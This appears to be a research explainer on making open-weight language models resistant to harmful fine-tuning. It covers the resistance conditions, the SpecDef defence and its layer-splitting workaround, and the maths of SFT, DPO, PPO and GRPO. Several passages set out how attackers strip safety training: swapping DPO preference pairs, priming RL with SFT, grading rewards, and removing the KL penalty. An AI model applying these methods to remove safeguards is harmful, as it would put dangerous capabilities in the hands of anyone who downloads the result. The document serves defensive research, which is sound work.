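# Immunising language models against harmful preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

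## What immunising a model means

In AI safety research, immunising a language model means altering it before release so that later training cannot easily make it harmful. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train these weights on enormous quantities of text, some of it dangerous. They then give the model safety training, using harmful requests paired with refusals, or judgements of which of two answers is better, until a refusal becomes the likely response to a harmful request.

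After safety training, a model can still write most of what it could write before. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model, and that a little more training can bring them back.

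In harmful fine-tuning, someone trains a safety-trained model further so that it will carry out harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues compromised safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that the attack also worked on Llama-2, whose weights are public. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that harmfulness rises steadily with the number of training steps when the data are harmful, but hardly changes when the data are sentences labelled for sentiment. The attacked model also became more likely to produce harmful answers that were absent from the attack data, which may partly explain why so few examples are enough.

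A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still intervene at this point, by screening the data that customers upload or by withdrawing the resulting model. It can do neither for copies that people download and run themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the release of weights one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back, and says safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply. It adds that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done so themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Any protection the developer wants after release must therefore be in the weights beforehand.

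### The four conditions

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a defence of this kind would have to achieve. They begin with the attack, which they treat as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{t\le T}\; \mathrm{mean}_{(X,Y)\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\,Y\big)$$

Here $M_{\theta[t]}$ is the model after $t$ training steps, $X$ is a harmful prompt and $Y$ is the response the attacker wants to it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives $Y$ a low probability. The attacker has at most $T$ training steps to lower the average loss over a harmful dataset. The framework excludes attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since no change to another model's weights would stop them.

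Resistance, the first condition, requires the defender to choose a proxy metric $f$, a procedure that scores how harmful the model's answers are, and a threshold $\phi$, the highest score the defender will accept. Huang and colleagues found several metrics in use. Some researchers count the share of answers that a moderation model flags, others ask GPT-4 to rate answers on a five-point scale, and others search the answers for set phrases. For the threshold, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues suggest the score of the original safety-trained model before any attack. They also mention a laxer option, which requires only that the attacked model be less harmful than an undefended model that has been successfully attacked, but they do not think this should count as an actual defence.

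Strong resistance means that an immunised model $M^*$ never crosses the threshold, however long the attacker trains:

$$f\big(M^*_{\theta[t]},\, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

Weak resistance allows a crossing but demands that it come late. The formula in the paper, $\max_t f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi$, is loosely written, and read literally it repeats the strong condition. The accompanying text makes the intention clear: the defender wants to maximise the number of steps that the attacker needs to pass the threshold. One can write that number as

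$$t_{\text{break}} = \min\big\{\,t : f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\,\big\}$$

and call the model weakly resistant for a budget $T$ if $t_{\text{break}} > T$.

To illustrate the difference, suppose $f$ is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model carries out, the defender sets $\phi$ at 10%, and an attacker fine-tunes both the original and the immunised model on the same data.

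| Training steps (invented figures) | Original model | Immunised model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 41% | 3% |
| 100 | 78% | 4% |
| 200 | 90% | 7% |
| 400 | 92% | 26% |
| 800 | 93% | 71% |

The original model passes 10% before the first check. The immunised model is still at 7% after 200 steps but has passed 10% by step 400. If its score did not spike between checks, the defender can claim weak resistance for a budget of 200 steps, but not 400. A single crossing at any step rules out strong resistance. Better results in the table could not have established strong resistance either, because a model that stays under 10% for 800 steps might still cross at step 801. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues therefore expect strong resistance to need a theoretical proof.

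A step count also means little without the training settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained defended models on hazardous biology and counted the steps until each scored above 60% on a test of that knowledge. One of the defences was TAR, which simulates attacks while it trains the model. At a very low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, it passed 60% in about 66 steps, compared with 20 for an undefended model. Since the attacker chooses the learning rate, TAR's resistance in this test is better measured by the 66 steps. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that researchers have reversed this whole class of techniques by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

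Much of the theory since 2024 treats resistance as slowness. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, work with the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio between the sharpest and the gentlest curvature of the harmful loss. For well-behaved losses and a suitable step size, a classical result bounds the distance left to the attacker's optimum $\theta^*$ after $t$ steps:

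$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2$$

A large $\kappa$ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly. But Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object that the right-hand side is only an upper bound, so the attacker's training may converge much faster than the bound does. Their analysis adds a second requirement, that the harmful loss be nearly flat around the released weights.

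Rosati, Zeng and colleagues go further and prove a limit on defences that work by slowing training. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges the factors by which selected layers stretch their inputs and inserts compensating layers, so that the model's outputs stay the same while training becomes unstable at any useful learning rate. An attacker who knows this can split each altered layer into $k$ layers, which reduces a stretching factor of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ and restores normal training. Splitting the layers makes the model larger. In a test on a small model, it gave between four and ten times as many parameters, depending on how much the defender had enlarged the factors. A budget counted only in training steps would not include this increase in size. They conclude that slowing an attacker down cannot give security guarantees, and they know of no method with theoretical guarantees of resistance.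 Defenders can currently claim only weak resistance. Because one team can publish a stripped model for everyone, the budget that matters is that of the best-resourced attacker likely to try.

The second condition, stability, stops the defender from buying resistance with a useless model. On a reference dataset of harmless tasks, a capability measure $g$ should come out about the same for the immunised model as for the original, both before any attack:

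$$g\big(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}\big) \approx g\big(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The third condition, generalisation, is needed because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A model immunised with one set of harmful examples, $D_{\text{harm}}$, should resist an attack that uses another set, $D'_{\text{harm}}$, with no examples in common. In the easier version, both sets come from the same domain, such as toxic text. In the harder version, the defender immunises against toxic text and the attacker trains on answers to criminal questions. The paper leaves open how much generalisation to expect in the harder version.

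Trainability, the last, requires that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes at about the usual cost. For a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$, and with $g$ now read as a loss,

$$\min_{\theta} g\big(M^*_{\theta[t_1]}, D_{\text{ok}}\big) \approx \min_{\theta} g\big(M_{\theta[t_2]}, D_{\text{ok}}\big), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

so that the immunised model reaches about the same performance in $t_1$ steps as the original does in $t_2$. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues make this one optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune at all is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They recommend it on practical grounds: if immunisation blocks ordinary work, ordinary users will have a reason to break it. SpecDef fails here, since it obstructs training on all data alike.

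A model can meet some of the conditions and fail others, as a small demonstration in the 2024 paper shows. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model towards refusals and away from harmful answers, then attacked it by training it on 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4 rated its replies to 80 other questions from 1 (harmless) to 5. The threshold was 1.22, the model's score before immunisation, and after 75 steps of attack the immunised model still scored 1.22. Immunisation had also preserved its performance on ordinary text. However, the model could no longer learn a harmless task, and by the end of the attack its replies were strings of disconnected words, so the low harmfulness score came from a model that could hardly answer anything. The researchers say that the run shows neither strong nor weak resistance. It was too short, and they report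 that higher learning rates led to harmful behaviour.

Papers differ on whether such a collapse should count as success. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues used the term "immunisation" rather than "self-destruction" partly because a defender may need the model to keep working after an attack. Two years later, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues counted collapse as a success for the defender.

### Other defences and other attacks

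Huang and colleagues sort defences by when the defender acts: during pre-training, during safety training (which they call the alignment stage), during the user's fine-tuning, or after it. Immunisation covers defences applied before the model's release. Most immunisation methods belong to the alignment stage, where Nguyen and colleagues place their own. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead act during pre-training, filtering dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues note that such a model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it later.

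Defences at the fine-tuning stage work only if the defender controls the training run. The host of a fine-tuning service might screen uploaded data or mix refusals into it. Screening can miss harmful examples, and a moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested let through 7.71% of them. Repairs after fine-tuning work only if the defender has the trained model. Antidote, for instance, identifies the weights responsible for harmful behaviour and sets them to zero. Someone who has downloaded the weights will skip the screening and has no reason to hand the model back for repair.

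In the threat model that Huang and colleagues describe, the user of a fine-tuning service supplies data but cannot choose the learning rate or the number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls those settings, within a training budget. Good results against the first attacker are therefore only weak evidence that a defence will work against the second.

Harmful fine-tuning also differs from jailbreaks and backdoors, which are better known. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a finished model's safety training, and it leaves the weights unchanged. A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker puts into the weights before release and that must stay hidden from the defender. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights after release and needs no secrecy. Immunisation does not protect against jailbreaks, but Rosati, Wehner and colleagues ask defenders to check that it has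 not made jailbreaking easier.

### A definition for supervised fine-tuning

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues say that their framework applies only to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given responses to given prompts. They ask later defences to consider reinforcement learning, where the model generates responses and a score determines which of them become more likely. They also include direct preference optimisation (DPO) under reinforcement learning, although it trains on fixed pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as preferred. They include it because it is popular and because Yi and colleagues had already used it to remove safeguards, just by swapping the preferred and rejected responses.

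People outside the laboratories were doing similar things. When Rosati, Wehner and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2024, they got 267 results for the word "uncensored" alone. Of the seven models they describe in detail, three were made with DPO or a reversed form of it. Some of the seven started from models with no safety training, so not all of them involved an attack on safeguards.

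Defence research has mostly addressed the original case, supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues list eleven alignment-stage defences in a table of selected work and give supervised fine-tuning as the method for every one. They call defences for preference data under-explored.

The restriction matters because the definition includes the attacker's objective. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues call a model immunised "against harmful training", and harmful training is the optimisation problem above, with a fixed target response $Y$ and a loss that rises as the model assigns $Y$ a lower probability. Showing that this loss stays high is evidence only about attackers who supply target responses. Reinforcement learning does not require $Y$, only a score for whatever the model writes. The paper's threat model already allows for this, since an attacker who holds the weights can change the loss function.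 A model could meet all four conditions as written and still be vulnerable to an attacker who changes the loss.

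## How supervised, preference and reinforcement training change a model

The training methods available to an attacker all come from ordinary model development. They include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms that recur in research on harmful training, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

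They all act on the same quantity, the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. A language model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product over the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ of the response:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training consists of many small steps, each built from gradients of the form $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This gradient is the direction of weight change that most quickly raises the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The methods differ in which responses they use and in the number by which they multiply each gradient. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, writes SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO in this form.

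A toy case makes the multipliers easy to compare. Suppose a model can answer a harmful prompt in only two ways, by refusing or by complying, and complies with probability $p$. It computes $p$ from a single score $z$, called a logit:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{d\log p}{dz} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{d\log(1-p)}{dz} = -p$$

A value of $p = 0.01$ corresponds to $z \approx -4.6$, and $p = 0.000001$ to $z \approx -13.8$. Below, a method's "push" is the slope of its objective with respect to $z$, and a positive push makes compliance more likely.

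### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the responses in a dataset $D$ of prompts and responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. Each training step moves against the gradient of the loss, which raises the log-probability of each response in the data. The multiplier is 1 for every response, regardless of quality.

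If the dataset contains the compliant response, the push is $1-p$, which is 0.99 when $p = 0.01$ and 0.999999 when $p = 0.000001$. SFT therefore pushes hardest when the model is least likely to comply. The push weakens only as the model learns the response, falling to 0.1 when $p = 0.9$.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO starts from an objective that developers had previously pursued with RL. They wanted responses with a high reward $r(x,y)$ from a model that stayed close to a frozen copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

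$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises the divergence.

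Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the exact solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only the difference between two rewards matters here, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor any sampling during training. With $\hat r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ standing in for the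 reward, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

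Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly relative to the reference. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

An attacker would mark compliance as preferred and refusal as rejected. At the start the trained model is identical to the reference, so both values of $\hat r$ are zero and the factor is one half. Raising compliance contributes $1-p$ and lowering refusal contributes $p$, which gives

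$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[(1-p) + p\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}$$

The push does not depend on the probability of compliance. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.05 whether the model complies once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

### The plain policy gradient

RL researchers call a model that chooses among actions a policy, and the simplest way to train one is to follow the gradient of its average reward. Without the KL penalty, the objective is

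$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $D$ now contains only prompts. The responses come from the model itself. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is the expected reward for the prompt, and the advantage $A$ is the response's reward minus that baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

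Suppose the attacker gives a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, and sets the baseline to the expected reward, which is $p$. A compliant response has advantage $1-p$ and contributes $(1-p)^2$ to the push. A refusal has advantage $-p$ and contributes $(-p)(-p) = p^2$, because lowering refusal also raises compliance. The average over what the model actually writes is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

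For $p = 0.01$ this is 0.0099, a hundredth of the push under SFT. For $p = 0.000001$ it is about 0.000001.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) explains the gap by rewriting the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. The target response gets a reward of 1, every other response gets 0, and the result is multiplied by $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. In the toy case, multiplying RL's $p(1-p)$ by $1/p$ gives SFT's $1-p$. The $1/p$ factor, which RL lacks, exactly offsets the rarity of the response being taught.

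### PPO

Generating responses is slow, so a trainer would like to take several steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy destructively. PPO compares the current model with the one that wrote the batch, and removes the incentive to go far beyond it:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

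The average is over tokens, and $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$. The clip function keeps the ratio $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$. A token contributes $\rho_t A_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ to the gradient until its ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ if $A_t$ is positive, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ if $A_t$ is negative. Past that limit, it contributes nothing. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so PPO reduces to a policy gradient. In the toy case, its expected push is then also $p(1-p)$ if the advantages are accurate.

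Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO scored 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and the same objective without clipping or a penalty scored $-0.39$.

The $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the denominator is the model that produced the samples, and the trainer replaces it with the current model before each new round of sampling. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending against harmful RL, puts the frozen reference model there instead. This is probably a slip in notation, since Schulman and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath* and the more recent *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) all use $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

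Taken literally, the frozen version would protect the model. With $p = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, compliant samples would stop contributing once $p$ passed 0.012. Refusals would stop contributing once their probability fell from 0.99 to 0.792, and training would stall with $p$ near 0.21. Under the standard ratio, the next round starts at 0.21 and can reach about 0.37 before clipping stops it, and later rounds go further, so clipping limits the change in each round but not the total change.

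To estimate the advantages, PPO trains a second network, the value model $V$, which predicts the reward still to come after each token. Writing $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens so far, and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the usual estimate is

$$A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) \gamma - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta_t$ measures whether the response turned out better or worse than predicted at one step. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduce the weight of later steps. *DeepSeekMath* notes two drawbacks for language models: the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train because only the last token normally receives a reward.

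### GRPO

GRPO does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The objective otherwise resembles PPO's, with a KL penalty added to the loss:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{mean}_i\,\mathrm{mean}_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

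Here $\mathrm{mean}_t$ averages over the tokens of response $i$ and $\mathrm{mean}_i$ over the group, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the PPO ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, and $\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$ estimates the divergence from the reference model at that token. *DeepSeekMath* derives the gradient for the first step after sampling, when the ratios are 1. Writing $u_{i,t}$ for the reference model's probability of the token divided by the current model's, one can put it as

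$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{mean}_i\,\mathrm{mean}_t\,\big(A_i + \beta(u_{i,t} - 1)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\Big]$$

The $\beta$ term is negative for a token that has become more likely than under the reference model, so it pushes that token's probability back down.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the reward part does when every reward is 1 or 0. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, if $k$ of the $G$ responses earn a 1, the push in a two-response model is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight responses, it is 0.33 if one complies and 0.5 if four do. If all eight refuse, the advantages are all zero and the reward part does not change the model. Groups with all-zero advantages are common even in ordinary training, and Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for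 groups of eight on a dataset of 215,608 maths problems.

Averaging their formula over random groups of eight gives an expected push of about 0.026 when the probability of a compliant response is $p = 0.01$, even though 92% of groups contain only refusals. This is larger than the plain policy gradient's 0.0099 because the formula divides by the standard deviation. At $p = 0.000001$, the expected push is only about 0.0000026, since one group in 125,000 contains a compliant response.

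| Method | Push at the start | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $1-p$ | 0.99 | 0.999999 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta/2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected policy gradient | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | average of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ | 0.026 | 0.0000026 |

Larger groups are less likely to consist entirely of refusals. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, which at $p = 0.01$ would cut the share of all-refusal groups to about 53%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that people often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because GRPO's advantages depend entirely on comparing responses within the group.

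### Responses from a dataset or from the model

The small RL figures in the table are averages over many samples, most of which contain no compliance. In 10,000 responses from a model with $p = 0.000001$, the chance of seeing a compliant response is about 1%. If one does appear, it contributes nearly 1 to the policy gradient, about as much as a training example does under SFT. Feng and colleagues base their defence on RL's dependence on sampling compliant responses.

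Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of the result. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the average reward the model earns on prompt $x$. For rewards between $-1$ and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma_x\,\big(\mathrm{STD}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the response length, $\gamma_x$ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's logits, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. If nearly every response earns the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is poor. They prove a similar bound for PPO. SFT has no corresponding problem, because its gradient normally stays large until the loss is nearly minimal.

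Razin and colleagues say this is likely to happen in several situations, including when training tries to reverse an existing behaviour, as harmful RL does with a model that reliably refuses. In a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, three had many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied, and RL raised those rewards little. Raising the learning rate or encouraging more varied responses did not solve the problem, but a short phase of SFT before RL worked much better. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts followed by RL reached 96% of the reward achieved when the SFT phase used all the prompts. In the toy case, a few SFT steps would raise $p$ above the range where sampling finds nothing.

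DPO avoids the problem because its data already contain the preferred response. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses and people choose between them, but Rafailov and colleagues expect most users to use existing preference datasets. In both cases, the pairs stay fixed throughout training.

Training on fresh samples from the current model can have an advantage later in training. *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of a method that generates answers to maths problems, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with SFT. One version takes all its answers from the starting model, and the other keeps sampling from the current model. The two versions performed about equally early on, when the current model was still similar to the starting model, but later the version with fresh samples was clearly ahead.

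Sampling also affects how much else in the model changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models' scores fell. The best predictor of this drop was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, although the fit was much looser for language models ($R^2 = 0.71$) than in a small image-classification experiment (0.96).

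Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the responces come from. RL can reinforce only responses the model already sometimes writes, so it tends to settle on a nearby solution, whereas SFT pulls the model towards whatever the dataset contains. In their image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model forgot even less than RL did, which supports this explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT forgets more. This was surprising because RL's objective favours concentrating probability on a few good responses. In simulations with simple bell curves, RL forgot less only when the starting distribution had several peaks, as a language model's presumably does.

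Either method can use data from a different source. For example, *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the SFT objective but uses sampling to rewrite existing training data to look more like the model's own output.

### Raising some responses and lowering others

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the training responses, and all other responses become less likely because probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs each response to make more likely with one to make less likely. Reinforcement learning (RL) lowers the probability of any response with a negative advantage.

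Lowering refusal is the same as raising compliance when there are only two possible responses, but not when there is a third. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.98, complies with probability 0.01 and writes gibberish with probability 0.01, and each response has its own logit. Lowering the log-probability of refusal pushes the compliance and gibberish logits up by 0.01 each, so penalising refusals alone would favour gibberish as much as compliance. Raising the log-probability of compliance pushes its logit up by 0.99 and the other two down. DPO combines the two effects, which add up to $+1$ for compliance, $-1$ for refusal and 0 for gibberish before they are multiplied by $\beta/2$.

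Penalties still make RL more efficient when the reward separates good responses from bad. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO outperformed the method that reinforced all fresh correct answers equally and did not penalise wrong ones. But penalties do not seem to explain why RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained with an RL method without negative examples also stayed close to the starting model. They note that Lai and colleagues had attributed the reduced forgetting to negative examples.

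### The reference model and the KL penalty

Ordinary SFT has no reference model. The starting weights influence where training goes, but no term in the loss charges for leaving them.

The DPO loss contains the reference model, which is why *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit. If training has raised the compliance logit by $\Delta$ since the start, the push in the toy case is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. With a larger $\beta$, the push starts stronger and fades sooner. Raising $p$ from 0.000001 to 0.5 requires $\Delta \approx 13.8$. Over that range, the push falls from 0.05 to 0.02 with $\beta = 0.1$, and from 0.25 to 0.0005 with $\beta = 0.5$. The implicit constraint slows this kind of training but sets no point at which it must stop, because the push never reaches zero when the label always favours compliance, which in the Bradley-Terry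 model corresponds to an unlimited difference in reward.

In RL the penalty is explicit. PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward at each token:

$$r_t = r_\varphi(x, y_{\le t}) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the score from the reward model. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, as shown above. With rewards of 1 and 0, the toy objective including the penalty has a push of $p(1-p)(1-\beta\Delta)$. This is zero at $\Delta = 1/\beta$, so the penalty sets a definite stopping point.

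With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of compliance can grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that starts at $p = 0.01$ ends above 99%, and one that starts at $p = 0.000001$ ends at only about 2%. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, both would end above 99%. A KL penalty protects a safety-trained model only if the penalty is large enough and the model starts far enough from compliance. A defender cannot count on the penalty, because whoever runs the training chooses $\beta$ and can set it to zero.

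### What the two-response example leaves out

In a real network, logits do not change independently, because the same weights produce the responses to every prompt. A training step on one harmful request therefore also changes the answers to others, which can help or hinder the attacker. Shared weights also mean that DPO can make both the preferred and rejected responses less likely, which cannot happen in the toy case. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can still fall if the rejected one becomes less likely faster.

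Real responses are long, so any particular one is extremely improbable. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. RL can still work because it rewards any response that the scorer counts as compliant, not just one exact text, and $p$ is the combined probability of all such responses. SFT instead trains the model on an exact text, token by token.

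Rewards can also be graded. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of harmful RL, scores responses as 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight score 0 and one slightly compliant answer scores 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so this answer has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. Training can then move from slight to fuller compliance even if no early sample complies fully, so the toy model's figure for $p = 0.000001$ may understate an attacker's chances.

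The optimiser also changes the size of the steps. Adam, a common choice, rescales gradients by their recent size, so DPO's push of 0.05 does not mean that it trains about twenty times more slowly than SFT. Rescaling helps less when compliance is rare. Razin and colleagues point out that Adam normalises the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts whose rewards hardly vary still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. The problem persisted in their experiments, which used Adam. If every GRPO group in a batch contains only refusals, the reward gradient is zero, so rescaling it has no effect.

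### Safety training and its reversal

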